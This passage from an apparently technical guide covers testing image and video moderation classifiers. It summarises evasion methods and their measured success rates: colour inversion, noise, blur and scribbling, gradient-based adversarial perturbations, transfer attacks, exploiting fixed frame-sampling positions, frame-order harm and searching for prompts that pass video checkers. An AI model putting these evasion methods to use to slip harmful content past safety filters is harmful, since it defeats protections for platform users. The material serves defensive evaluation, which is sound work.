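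The test should also include two simpler ways of choosing which regions to change. The first is a shuffled map, which keeps the same weights but assigns them to the wrong regions. If it does as well as the real map, the gain comes from concentrating on a few regions rather than from finding the right ones. The second is a fixed preference for the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put the subject. If the real map does no better than this preference, it isn't worth computing.

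Small advantages take many tries to detect. With one try per image, a tester would need about 600 images for each method to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 11 percent from one of 6.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the map gave region A only 35 percent of the weight, the map-guided success rate would be 8.3 percent, and the tester would need about 3,300 images for each method.

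## Testing with altered and adversarial images

Methods for altering an image that the classifier blocks differ in how much they use the classifier's responses. A fixed alteration, such as inverting the colours, does not depend on them; the tester applies it and reads the new verdict. Random noise and blur are almost as simple, but the tester may try several strengths to see which change the verdict. Alterations copied from real users draw on the responses indirectly, because people tend to repeat whatever got their last picture past a filter. Optimised perturbations use the responses most, since the tester computes each change from how the model reacts to the image. Attention-guided alteration also uses information from inside the model, but often only to choose where to make the change.

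### Fixed alterations

In their July 2026 audit, Alecci and colleagues used seven alterations, three of them fixed, and adapted none to the service they were testing. The table gives the share of initially flagged images that passed moderation after each fixed alteration.

| Alteration | Amazon, pornography | Google, pornography | OpenAI, pornography | OpenAI, UnsafeBench | OpenAI, memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
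| Colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

The services' performance on the original images poorly predicted their performance on altered ones. Of the 1,000 unaltered pornographic images, Google's service let through 15, Amazon's 38 and OpenAI's 88. Inverting the colours got another 423 past Amazon's service, compared with 74 past OpenAI's and 62 past Google's. A customer who compared the services only on unaltered images would have preferred Amazon's to OpenAI's without learning of its weakness to colour inversion. Converting the images to greyscale changed the ranking again, and OpenAI's service was the least stable of the three.

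OpenAI's service changed its verdict on inverted images about four times as often for UnsafeBench as for the pornography sample. One likely reason is that more of the UnsafeBench images started close to the threshold. An explicit photograph with a very high score can stay blocked even if inversion lowers that score, while a slight drop can change the verdict on a borderline image. The service flagged 91 percent of the pornography sample but only 23 percent of the UnsafeBench images, which fits this explanation. A tester can check it by comparing the original scores of the images whose verdicts changed with those of the images whose verdicts didn't.

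The verdict on a borderline image may also change for trivial reasons, such as saving the file again. A tester should therefore resave each original with no other changes, submit it a second time and count how many verdicts change. If 3 percent change after resaving alone, a rate of 4 percent for greyscale copies is little evidence that removing colour affects the classifier.

Averaged over the alterations, self-harm images in UnsafeBench got through most often, followed by sexual ones. Violent images got through least often at most of the similarity limits the researchers tried.

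The meme results are harder to interpret because the memes come from a collection Meta built to test detection of hateful messages, and OpenAI's service doesn't score images for hate. It flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 memes, presumably for violence or one of the other harms it covers. The 21.47 percent therefore applies to memes flagged for those reasons, and is weak evidence about how well the service handles hateful ones.

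### Random noise and blur

The audit's other four alterations were two kinds of noise and two kinds of blur. With no limit on strength, the two blurs changed the verdict of OpenAI's service on 86 and 89 percent of the eligible pornographic images, slightly less than noise did. With the same limit on visible damage for all three services, scattered black and white dots got 30 percent of the images past OpenAI's service, 32 percent past Google's and 46 percent past Amazon's.

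Qu and colleagues got almost the opposite result when they added random noise to images from UnsafeBench. Five task-specific classifiers kept the correct verdict on at least 99.9 percent of the images. The two findings are compatible because Qu and colleagues used noise so faint that people would hardly notice it. A claim that a classifier withstands noise is meaningless unless it states how strong the noise was.

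Noise and blur also occur in pictures that nobody has tried to disguise. Phones take grainy photographs in the dark, and people repost screenshots of screenshots. Failures under moderate noise or blur are therefore better evidence of how a classifier handles ordinary uploads than failures under colour inversion, provided the tester matches the strength of the noise or blur to that in pictures the platform's users post.

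### Alterations copied from users

Testers can also start with alterations that people already use to evade moderation. OASIS, a tool that Wang and colleagues built in 2023 for pictures of harmful text, uses the 21 alterations from their pilot study of 240 evasive images that users had posted.

The team used it to test five commercial services. The table gives the error-finding rates for abusive text and lists the six most common alterations separately. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published figures.

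| Alteration | Share of the 240 images | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbling | 46.3% | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| Reversed text order | 14.9% | 8% | 4% | 48% | 22% | 26% |
| Blurring | 14.6% | 90% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation | 7.9% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Mirroring | 7.5% | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless images added around it | 5.4% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 10% | 6% |
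| All 21, counted equally | | 56% | 48% | 62% | 57% | 41% |
| All 21, weighted by use | | 35% | 33% | 52% | 48% | 36% |

The abstract of the OASIS paper gives the highest rate, "up to 100%", which is correct but applies only to the most effective alterations. Scribbling, by far the most common choice among users, was one of the less effective ones. Weighting each alteration by how often it appeared in the 240 images lowers the average for every service, including from 56 to 35 percent for Google's. The weighted average better estimates how a service would handle altered posts like those in the pilot study.

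The estimate is still rough. Every published rate is a multiple of 2 percent, so each probably comes from 50 pictures. Three failures in 50 give a rate of 6 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 2 to 16 percent. Weighting also cannot correct for how the pilot study collected its pictures. The researchers used pictures that people had managed to post, so alterations that the platforms caught at once would be rare or missing.

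The same team's second tool, DUO, splits a harmful message between a picture and some text or speech. It takes its words from collections of real messages, but nobody had observed users splitting messages this way before the test. Human reviewers rated the realism of the results at about 4 out of 5. For images, Wang and colleagues found error finding rates between 33 percent, for Alibaba's service on pornography, and 99.8 percent, for Baidu's on malicious advertising. For videos, the rates ran from 0 to 100 percent. Baidu's video service caught every advertisement split between a picture and written text, although its image service had missed nearly all of them. Test results for a company's image moderation may therefore be a poor guide to its video moderation.

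DUO's high rates may also come from a few weaknesses. The tool builds all its sentences for a given type of harm from a single pattern, such as a product followed by contact details. A service that cannot handle the pattern will fail on nearly every test case, and the tester will count one problem hundreds of times.

Both teams also tested the services on 150 unaltered harmful images collected from the internet, and both report an average detection rate of 97.8 percent. The identical figures are odd because one paper covers Microsoft's service where the other covers Amazon's. At least one figure may not describe exactly the services in its paper. All these results come from software that was current in late 2022 or early 2023, so a tester today can reuse the alterations but would need to measure the rates again.

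Retraining models on the failures reduced their error finding rates. Wang and colleagues retrained two research image classifiers after adding 100 of DUO's successful test cases to each one's training data. The rates fell from 75–94 percent to 2.5–5.7 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the original test data. With OASIS, retraining a system that reads and classifies text in images reduced the rate from 100 to 36 percent for mirrored text and from 100 to 10 percent for changed fonts. Both retests used the same alterations or sentence patterns as the retraining, so the models may do worse on new ones.

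### How optimised perturbations work

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values that someone has computed to make a model give the wrong answer. It is usually small enough that a person sees no difference. The tester looks for the change *δ* that solves this problem:

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), with no pixel value changing by more than *ε*

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is the correct verdict, and *ε* is the limit on the change. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct verdict.

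An image can be changed in too many ways to test them all, so testers use the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss. In the simplest method, the tester changes every value once in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

These changes work because an image has so many pixel values, about 150,000 even in a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose that changing any one value by *ε* moves the harm score up or down by one unit. If the tester changes every value in the direction that lowers the score, it falls by 150,000 units. If the tester chooses the directions at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √150,000, or 390 units. The optimised change therefore moves the score nearly 400 times as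 far as random noise of the same strength. Real classifiers don't respond this evenly, but the example shows how random noise can barely affect a model's score while an optimised change that looks no different to a person makes the model fail.

### Results from UnsafeBench

In a benchmark published at a security conference in 2025, Qu and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images and resistance to perturbations. The images, half from the web and half AI-generated, cover 11 categories of harm. GPT-4V had the best overall F1 score, 0.709, using the majority vote of its answers to three prompts. LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two open vision-language models that answer questions about images, scored 0.549 and 0.559.

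The task-specific classifiers cover too few categories for the same comparison, but most can detect sexual images. In that category, their F1 scores ranged from 0.624 for NudeNet to 0.785 for the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The three vision-language models scored between 0.777 and 0.847. A classifier's training images also affected the results. MultiHeaded, trained on AI-generated images, scored 0.815 on AI-generated sexual images and 0.692 on real ones. NSFW_Detector was trained on real images and scored higher on those (0.783) than on AI-generated ones (0.678).

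For the perturbation tests, the researchers repeatedly sampled 500 images that each classifier had judged correctly. They report robust accuracy, the share of these images that the classifier still judges correctly after the alteration. The table gives results for images from the web, with the same limit on the size of the change throughout. The method in the last column looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest decision boundary.

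| Classifier | Random noise | One gradient step | Many steps | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 |

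The UnsafeBench project page reports more favourable figures, with robust accuracy above 0.608 for the vision-language classifiers and an average of 0.293 for NudeNet. These figures probably include random noise, which changed none of NudeNet's classifications, because the paper's averages for NudeNet include it and are almost the same, at 0.299 on web images and 0.290 on AI-generated ones. If only the three optimised methods are counted, NudeNet's average is about 0.07 on web images and 0.05 on AI-generated ones. LLaVA's is 0.65 and 0.57, and InstructBLIP's is 0.42 and 0.51.

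An average over attack methods still overstates how well a classifier resists evasion, since someone trying to get an image through needs only one method that works. Attacks using many gradient steps made all five task-specific classifiers get nearly every image wrong. Qu and colleagues conclude that building on a large pre-trained model makes a classifier more robust than training it from scratch, as NudeNet's developers did. The results for one-step attacks support this, but the other four classifiers all build on such a model and did no better than NudeNet against attacks with many steps.

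The vision-language models resisted the attacks better, though part of the difference may come from the search for adversarial images. Pushing one of these models away from its original answer can make it write something irrelevant, so the researchers had to push it towards the opposite verdict. Robust accuracy is an upper limit on how well a model would hold up, because it counts an image as safe from attack when the search fails, and a longer or better search might succeed.

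Most of the classifiers were easier to fool with AI-generated images than with web images. After one gradient step, the Stable Diffusion filter still classified 60 percent of the web images correctly, but only 35 percent of the AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers tended to be less confident about AI-generated images, and that the perturbations generally succeeded on images the classifiers were already less confident about. A tester could therefore have found many of these images with less work by ranking the pool by uncertainty.

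Training on more varied images also helped. After further training on UnsafeBench, LLaVA's robust accuracy was at least 0.926 under every method on the benchmark's test images, and at least 0.884 on a separate set of AI-generated images.

### Testing without access to the model

Calculating a gradient requires the model's internal parameters, so Qu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of the perturbation tests. Someone testing Amazon's, Google's or OpenAI's service has the same problem. Some methods estimate the gradient from the scores that a service returns, but they usually require many queries per image.

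The tester can also compute the perturbation on a stand-in model that is open to inspection, then check whether the altered image fools the target. This works when the two models rely on similar features. Alecci and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks succeeded much less often when the models differed in their training data, design or balance of classes. An outsider rarely knows enough about a commercial service to choose a closely matched stand-in.

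Adversarial images made to fool one model can be far less effective against another, even if both models do the same job. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) perturbed harmless images to cause false alarms. They succeeded about 76 to 86 percent of the time against the four moderation models they had full access to, but less than 4 percent of the time when they tried the images on a different model.

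Simple alterations are the baseline for any optimised method. Colour inversion takes one query per altered image and no knowledge of the service, and it got between 6 and 44 percent of the flagged pornographic images through. If perturbations made with a stand-in model change 5 percent of the verdicts, the tester has found real failures but could have found more with a standard photo editor. A low success rate with a stand-in also doesn't mean the service is robust, because the stand-in may have been a poor match for it.

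### What the failures say about ordinary uploads

To turn these results into a miss rate for a platform, the tester needs to know how often harmful uploads contain each alteration:

miss rate = Σ *s*<sub>*k*</sub> × *m*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of harmful uploads with alteration *k*, and *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the miss rate for images altered that way. Unaltered images count as one of the groups.

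On the pornography sample, Amazon's service missed 3.8 percent of the unaltered images. If it also missed those images after their colours were inverted, it would miss about 46 percent of the inverted images. On a platform where 1 percent of pornographic uploads had inverted colours, the overall miss rate would be about 4.2 percent, close to the 3.8 percent without any. If 20 percent had inverted colours, it would be about 12 percent.

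The shares can also change quickly, because people who learn that an alteration works will use it more and may tell others. A weakness to colour inversion is worth fixing even if nobody is exploiting it yet, because inverting an image's colours takes no skill.

Optimised perturbations require more skill and usually access to the model. They are probably very rare among ordinary uploads, so a robust accuracy of zero is almost no help in estimating a platform's current miss rate. The risk is higher for a platform that runs a public classifier such as NudeNet or Q16 unmodified, because anyone can download the same model and compute the perturbation on it.

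Alterations can also cause false alarms. Many people post black-and-white photographs or use colour filters, and a classifier might block some of these pictures even though they are harmless. The audit can't show how often this happens because it covered only images that the services had already flagged, and robust accuracy on UnsafeBench doesn't count false alarms separately. A tester can estimate the rate by applying the same alterations to a random sample of acceptable uploads and counting how many the classifier blocks only after the change.

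The shares *s*<sub>*k*</sub> have to come from the platform. Reviewers who are already labelling a random sample of uploads can record any visible alteration on the harmful ones, which adds only a few seconds per image. The sample should include both content the classifier blocked and content it let through. Otherwise, alterations the classifier handles well will be missing, as they probably were from the pilot study for OASIS.

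## Video: which moments are inspected and which are tested

A video moderation system selects which frames to inspect and can miss harm in the ones it skips. The tester separately chooses which videos to test, and sometimes which moments within them.

The system's choice of frames and the tester's choice of videos are easy to confuse because both can be called "uniform sampling". Researchers often use the term for evenly spaced frames, but a tester can also draw videos uniformly from a pool and send them to a system that picks its frames by content. VRank ranks videos for labelling, so it helps with the tester's choice but doesn't change which frames the classifier sees.

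Reviewers who label the test videos should watch them from start to finish. If they see only the frames that the system inspected, they will miss whatever the system skipped, and the tester will count those misses as correct approvals. The tester also has to decide whether to sample whole videos or individual moments. Sampling moments at random from all the footage makes a ten-minute video ten times as likely to be selected as a one-minute video, so the tester gets a failure rate across footage rather than across uploads.

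### How systems choose frames

Most commercial services inspect frames at even intervals. According to Mux's *Moderate a video*, Mux inspects one frame every 10 seconds by default, so it checks a 60-second video at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds. According to Stream's *Video Moderation*, Stream inspects one frame per second by default and gives the whole video the strictest verdict that any frame receives. Amazon's video service samples about two frames per second, according to AWS.

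Some systems inspect a fixed number of frames instead, which keeps the amount of processing per video predictable. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the gaps between frames then grow with the length of the video. Eight evenly spaced frames are 7.5 seconds apart in a one-minute video and 75 seconds apart in a ten-minute one. Stream also samples frames less often in long videos.

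Jittered sampling shifts each sampling position by a small random amount, which makes it harder to predict. Shot-based sampling divides the video into shots, usually at the cuts, and takes frames from each, so a long static shot doesn't use up most of the frames. Content-guided sampling scores frames, for example by how unusual they look or how well they match a question, and favours those with high scores. It can find a brief event that even spacing would skip, but only if the event raises the score.

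### Eight frames and a three-second segment

Suppose a 60-second clip contains one harmful 3-second segment, and the system inspects 8 frames. Assume it recognises the harm whenever one of those frames falls in the segment.

With evenly spaced frames and a random starting point, the frames are 7.5 seconds apart. The chance that one of them lands in the segment is 3/7.5, or 40 percent. With 8 frames drawn independently at random, each has a 3/60, or 5 percent, chance of landing there, and the chance of at least one hit is:

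1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>8</sup> = 0.34

Both methods put an average of 0.4 frames in the segment. Independently chosen frames do worse because two or more sometimes land in the segment together, and the extra ones are wasted. Evenly spaced frames can't land there together when the gaps are longer than the segment.

Jitter leaves the 40 percent chance of a hit unchanged if every moment is equally likely to be inspected and the shifts are too small to bring two frames within 3 seconds of each other.

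A system needs 20 evenly spaced frames to be certain of hitting the segment, while 20 independent random frames have only a 64 percent chance. Very short events are much harder to catch. Evenly spaced frames hit a 0.1-second flash only 20 percent of the time at two frames per second, and 1 percent of the time at one frame every 10 seconds.

### Testing the same clip again

If the system always inspects the same positions, resubmitting a clip produces the same frames, and a harmful segment that falls between them is never inspected. The hit rate of about 40 percent then applies to a collection of clips with the harm in different places. For any single clip, the chance of inspecting the harmful segment is either 0 or 100 percent.

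| How the system picks 8 frames | Hit in one test | At least one hit in five tests of the same clip |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, fixed positions | about 40% of clips | the same 40% of clips |
| Evenly spaced, new random start each time | 40% | 92% |
| Independent random frames | 34% | 87% |

If a system samples frames at fixed positions, submitting one clip 100 times tests only one set of frames. Even if the system blocks the clip every time, the tester can't use the rule of three to conclude that the miss rate is below 3 percent, because the same segment might get through every time if it came a few seconds later. To measure the effect of frame sampling on such a system, the tester has to vary where the harmful segment falls. If the system samples frames at random positions, repeated tests of the same clip do provide new information.

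Randomness also helps someone who uploads the harmful clip repeatedly. In this example, five uploads give a 99 percent chance that at least one copy gets through. The platform can reduce this risk by matching new uploads against videos it has already blocked.

Fixed positions are a more serious weakness if people know them. *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (Li and Wang, 2020) describes a cloud service that processed only the first frame of every second. Researchers had shown that if images were inserted at that rate, the service would label the video based on those images and ignore the rest of the footage.

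Shifting the whole grid by one random amount removes the permanent blind spots, but the frames still move together. Suppose a harmful picture appears for one second at the same point in every 7.5-second stretch of a one-minute video. With one random shift, either all 8 frames show the picture or none do, and the chance that they show it is 13 percent. Drawing a separate random frame from each stretch raises the chance that at least one frame shows it to 68 percent.

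Li and Wang's method falls between these two. It starts at a random point in the first stretch and adds a small random shift at each step. If a shift would carry a frame out of its stretch, the method reflects it back inside. The frames stay almost evenly spaced, every moment has the same chance of inspection, and the shifts add up until later positions no longer depend on the starting point. For harmful content that keeps recurring, Li and Wang prove that the chance that every frame misses it shrinks exponentially as the total amount of that content grows. In their test on YouTube videos, irregular spacing only slightly reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying topics.

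### InfoShot and very short events

InfoShot, which Zhao and colleagues published in March 2026, combines shot-based and content-guided sampling. An existing image model turns each frame into a list of numbers, and InfoShot measures how similar the lists are. At each possible boundary, it compares the frames just before with the frames just after:

boundary score = average similarity within the two groups − average similarity between them

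The score is high when each group is consistent but the two groups differ. InfoShot splits the video at the highest-scoring boundary and repeats until the number of shots is half its frame limit, so a limit of 8 frames would give four shots. It then takes two frames from each shot. The "common" frame resembles the rest of the shot and changes little from its neighbours. The "unique" frame differs most from the rest of the shot and from its neighbours.

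Zhao and colleagues tested it on SynFlash, their set of synthetic videos with briefly inserted pictures, which has 2,000 videos for each of four kinds of insertion. Each method could select one frame per two seconds of video. The table shows the share of videos in which at least one selected frame contained the inserted picture. VSUMM groups similar frames and takes one from each group, while TransNet V2 detects shot changes.

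| Inserted picture | Evenly spaced | VSUMM | TransNet V2 | InfoShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the background colours | 11% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Surrounded by flashing colours | 10% | 9% | 17% | 87% |
| Revealed by a wipe | 19% | 94% | 81% | 88% |
| Small picture within the frame | 11% | 9% | 10% | 65% |

The published averages are 84.7 percent for InfoShot and 11.8 percent for evenly spaced frames, although the four figures for even spacing average 12.9. Even spacing should score about this low by chance, since frames two seconds apart would hit a 0.2-second flash 10 percent of the time. The two methods that look for large visual changes did well when the insertion changed the whole picture and poorly when it was small or the background was already flashing.

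Selecting the right frame doesn't ensure that the classifier will recognise what is in it. In one test, a vision-language model looked at the selected frames and had to identify the inserted picture from four options. It was right 65.3 percent of the time with InfoShot's frames and 30.8 percent with evenly spaced ones. Assuming it guessed when the frames missed the picture, it recognised the picture about 70 to 75 percent of the time when the frames included it, whichever method chose them. Better frame selection can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. The pictures showed ordinary objects and animals, so the test doesn't measure how well a moderation classifier recognises harm.

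InfoShot's advantage was much smaller on real footage. Zhao and colleagues used existing collections of crime and violence videos in which people had marked the start and end of each event, and allowed each method one frame per 10 seconds of video. InfoShot hit 63.8 percent of the events, and evenly spaced frames hit 60.6 percent. On the surveillance videos alone, both hit 69.4 percent. Many of these events probably last long enough for evenly spaced frames to catch them.

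The researchers also report "substantially higher recall" for brief, evasive harmful content after deploying InfoShot in TikTok's moderation pipeline. They give no figure and don't describe how they measured recall. Their claim is evidence that the company found the method useful, but testers can't use it to estimate the size of the gain.

### When better frames make little difference

Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, tested several ways of choosing frames on 900 multiple-choice questions about 300 long videos. Every method gave the same model 8 frames per question. The model answered 46.2 percent of questions correctly with evenly spaced frames and 48.1 percent with the best of the other selection rules. The 95 percent interval for this 1.9-point gain ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 5.0, and none of the rules did significantly better than even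 spacing.

The usual equivalence test rules out gains of 5 points or more, but not gains of 3. Small samples would have been misleading. Lin repeatedly drew 200 of the 900 questions and compared his selection method with even spacing. In 35.8 percent of the draws, the difference had the opposite sign from the difference on all 900 questions.

The audit measured question answering, not moderation, and it did not include InfoShot. Many questions about a long video concern people or scenes that appear for minutes, so several sets of frames may contain the answer. Some questions depend on what someone says, which frames can't supply however they are chosen. But a moderation system may have to find a single harmful second. Lin also tried his method on two sets of 200 yes-or-no questions about crime and violence, where it gained 3.5 and 4.0 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

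Zhao and colleagues' own results are consistent with the audit. InfoShot and evenly spaced frames both scored 67.0 percent on short and medium-length videos from the same question-answering benchmark. Together, the two studies suggest that careful frame selection matters mainly when the harmful event is very short. A platform can estimate how common such events are by having reviewers record how long the harm lasts in a random sample of videos.

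### Harm that depends on the order of frames

A system can inspect every frame and still miss harm that depends on the order of the frames. For example, a clip of one person pushing another into a river might look like a rescue if the same frames were played backwards.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, studied this problem in systems that generate video from text. A common kind of checker gives each frame a harm score and blocks the video if the highest score passes a threshold:

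video score = max( *s*(*f*<sub>1</sub>), *s*(*f*<sub>2</sub>), …, *s*(*f*<sub>*T*</sub>) )

Here *s*(*f*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the score of frame *t*, and *T* is the number of frames. Shuffling the frames doesn't change the highest score, so the clip and its shuffle get the same verdict. If the shuffle is harmless and the checker correctly approves it, the checker will also approve the harmful original. The same holds for a model that averages information from all the frames without recording their order.

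The proof requires the checker to use every frame. A checker that inspects only fixed positions might give a clip and its shuffled version different verdicts, because shuffling can move an unsafe frame into an inspected position.

To see how often each problem occurs, Cao and colleagues generated four-second clips from a public benchmark of harmful ideas. The image classifier Q16 inspected 8 of the 97 frames in each clip. A vision-language model, acting as the oracle, classified each clip as harmful or not based on 8 frames shown in order. Q16 passed 107 clips that the oracle classified as harmful.

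The researchers then ran Q16 on all 97 frames of each clip. In 35 of the 107 clips, it flagged at least one frame that the checker hadn't inspected. In the other 72, every frame passed. The checker had inspected about two frames per second, the same rate as Amazon's service.

Some of the 72 clips may not show harm that is visible only in sequence, because Q16 may have misjudged individual frames. The researchers took 29 other clips that had passed Q16 on every frame and showed individual frames from them to a stronger model, which flagged 24 percent of the clips. Checking every frame also gives Q16 more chances to raise a false alarm, so some of the 35 clips may not contain an unsafe frame.

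A human study gives stronger evidence that order matters. The researchers showed 110 people 61 clips that had passed the checker and 64 harmless controls. Each person saw only one version of the material, such as the original videos, shuffled videos or single frames. To calculate the percentages, the researchers counted ratings above 50 on a 100-point harm scale as decisions to block.

| What people saw | Share blocked |
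|---|---|
| Original clips | 70.6% |
| The same clips, shuffled | 16.0% |
| The same clips, reversed | 12.9% |
| Single frames from the clips | 9.8% |
| Harmless control videos | 5.0% |

The change of order is a more likely reason for the drop than jerky motion. Shuffling makes a video jerky, which could make the action harder to recognise, but reversing it keeps the motion smooth, and people blocked even fewer of the reversed clips.

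Replacing the frame checker with a model that takes a whole video may not help, because that model may also ignore the order of the frames. Cao and colleagues tested X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a description, on 168 real action clips. Its average score was 0.2429 for the original clips and 0.2430 for the shuffled ones. A tester can use the same comparison to check whether a video model responds to frame order.

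### How judge errors change the rate

The oracle in the frame-order study was a model, so Cao and colleagues used the human ratings to correct one of their main results, which concerns 52 harmful actions whose individual stages look innocent. They generated four clips of each action from the benchmark's own wording, using random seeds they had kept separate because reused seeds inflated the apparent success of a search. For 17 of the 52 actions (32.7 percent), the checker passed at least one clip that the oracle labeled harmful. The share of clips with an unsafe frame that the checker skipped is also 32.7 percent (35 of 107), by coincidence.

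In the human study, a majority of viewers agreed with 87 percent of the oracle's "harmful" verdicts on the original clips. The researchers therefore multiplied the rate by 0.87:

32.7% × 0.87 = 28.5%

The correction removes cases that people wouldn't have blocked but doesn't add harmful clips that the oracle missed, so the true rate could be higher.

Multiplying by 0.87 also lowers the rate slightly too much, because each action counts once, however many of its four clips get through. The 17 actions produced 26 such clips, and an action with two successful clips still counts if people reject only one. If the oracle's mistakes are independent, the corrected rate is about 29 to 30 percent.

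A correction measured on one kind of input may not work for another. The oracle called 54 percent of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of viewers blocked only 11 percent of them. A tester who relied on the oracle for both the original and shuffled versions would greatly underestimate how much order matters to people.

The checker's threshold introduces more uncertainty than the oracle does. Cao and colleagues set it using only 30 harmless clips, and resampling those clips changed the threshold enough that the 32.7 percent rate could have been anywhere from 27 to 62 percent. That rate also applies only to actions that unfold in stages; over all 123 harmful ideas in the comparison, the rate was 13.8 percent. The study used a reconstructed checker rather than a live service.

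### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

A moderation system can miss harm in a video because it skipped the frames that show it or because the harm is visible only in sequence. To tell these causes apart, a tester with access to the system should start with a random sample of uploads. Reviewers watch each video in full, with sound, and mark where any harmful segment begins and ends. The tester then checks every frame of the harmful videos that the system approved.

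People can mark such segments fairly consistently. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026), two people independently marked 20 violent clips. On the typical clip, the time both marked was 78 percent of the time either marked, although on one clip it was only 18 percent.

For each missed video, the tester runs the system's frame classifier on every frame, at the same threshold, and compares the results with the frames the system inspected. Reviewers who haven't seen the video look at still frames from the marked segment in random order. Other reviewers watch the segment in its original order.

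| Check of every frame | What reviewers see | Likely cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an uninspected frame in the segment | Harm in that frame | The system skipped the frame |
| Flags no frame in the segment | Harm in at least one still | The classifier misjudged the frame |
| Flags no frame in the segment | Harm only when the frames play in order | The system did not use the order |

The tester should run the same check on a random sample of harmless videos. If it flags 40 of 100 missed videos but also 15 of 100 harmless ones, some of the 40 flags are probably false alarms, and counting them all would exaggerate the problem of skipped frames. Requiring the flagged frame to fall within the marked segment, and having a person confirm it, removes most of these false alarms.

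Checking every frame of a 60-second video at 24 frames per second means scoring 1,440 frames instead of 8. That is too much computation for all of a platform's traffic, but 100 missed videos would require only 144,000 frames. The sample must still be large enough to estimate what share of the misses each cause explains. In the frame-order study, the 95 percent Wilson interval for 35 of 107 clips runs from about 25 to 42 percent, or somewhat wider if clips of the same action tend to fail in the same way.

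Some harm may depend on the soundtrack. In Mokhtari and colleagues' study, the two reviewers used sound or speech in judging 86 and 94 percent of the clips they found violent, though the reviewer who judged more clips also used visual evidence for every one. Google's explicit-content detector doesn't analyze audio, according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos*. Reviewers should therefore record whether a segment would still be harmful with the sound off, so that the tester doesn't attribute to the frames harm that was only in the audio.

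An outside tester usually can't see which frames a service inspected, but can submit the marked segment as a separate video. If the service blocks the segment but approves the full video, it likely skipped the relevant frames in the full video, because inspected frames are closer together in a short video. If it approves both, the tester can't tell whether the classifier misjudged a frame or ignored the order of the frames, but the reviewers' answers about the stills can help distinguish the two.

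## Comparing targeted and random testing fairly

In the running example, labeling 1,000 suspect images finds 60 misses, while labeling 1,000 images from the whole pool finds only about 10. This comparison is fair in that both testers have the same pool and the same number of labels, but it leaves out the effort of identifying the suspect images. The methods in published comparisons often differ in more than this effort, which can make one look better for reasons unrelated to how it chooses inputs.

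### What both methods must share

| Hold equal | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Input pool | One method may search a pool that contains more failures |
| Threshold | The same image may be a failure for one method and a correct verdict for the other |
| Oracle | A stricter reviewer will count more failures |
| Labels | The method with more labels has more chances to find a failure |
| Queries | One method may get several tries per image and the other only one |
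| Computing time | A slow method gets hours that the other could have spent on more tests |

The label count should include any labels that a method needs before it starts, such as those on VRank's training examples. If a tester labels 500 images to train a ranking model and another 500 from the top of the resulting ranking, the random tester should get 1,000 labels.

Reviewers should not know which method chose an image, since they may look harder for a failure in an image they consider suspicious. The tester can hide the method by mixing all the images into one queue.

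Labels, queries and computing time are hard to equalise at once because methods use them in different proportions. A practical solution is to compare the methods twice, once with equal labels and once with equal total cost. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, some versions of XMutant lost their lead when the comparison included the time spent on attention maps.

### Repeated runs and paired results

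One random sample is a poor baseline because the number of misses it finds varies by chance. When the miss rate is 1 percent, a random sample of 1,000 labeled inputs usually contains between 4 and 17 misses. If targeted testing finds 60 misses with the same number of labels, it could look anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 times as good as random testing, depending on the random sample.

If the whole pool already has labels, the tester can repeat both selections hundreds of times with little extra work and compare the averages. Otherwise, each run needs new labels, and the tester should at least report an uncertainty interval for each count. A small comparison can make the worse method look better, as Lin's audit of frame selection showed.

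When both methods start from the same inputs, the tester can compare the results input by input. Cao and colleagues took 123 harmful ideas for generated videos and compared the benchmark's own wording with an automated search for wordings more likely to get a harmful clip past the checker. Only the search succeeded for 18 ideas, and only the original wording succeeded for 9. The two methods had the same result for the other 96.

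McNemar's test uses only the 27 ideas on which the methods differed. If neither method were better, each of those ideas would be like a coin toss, and 27 tosses would split 18 to 9 or more unevenly about 12 percent of the time. So the search may be better, but the evidence is weak. If the search's true advantage were two to one on ideas where the methods differ, a study would need roughly 310 ideas to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level.

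### Counting distinct failures

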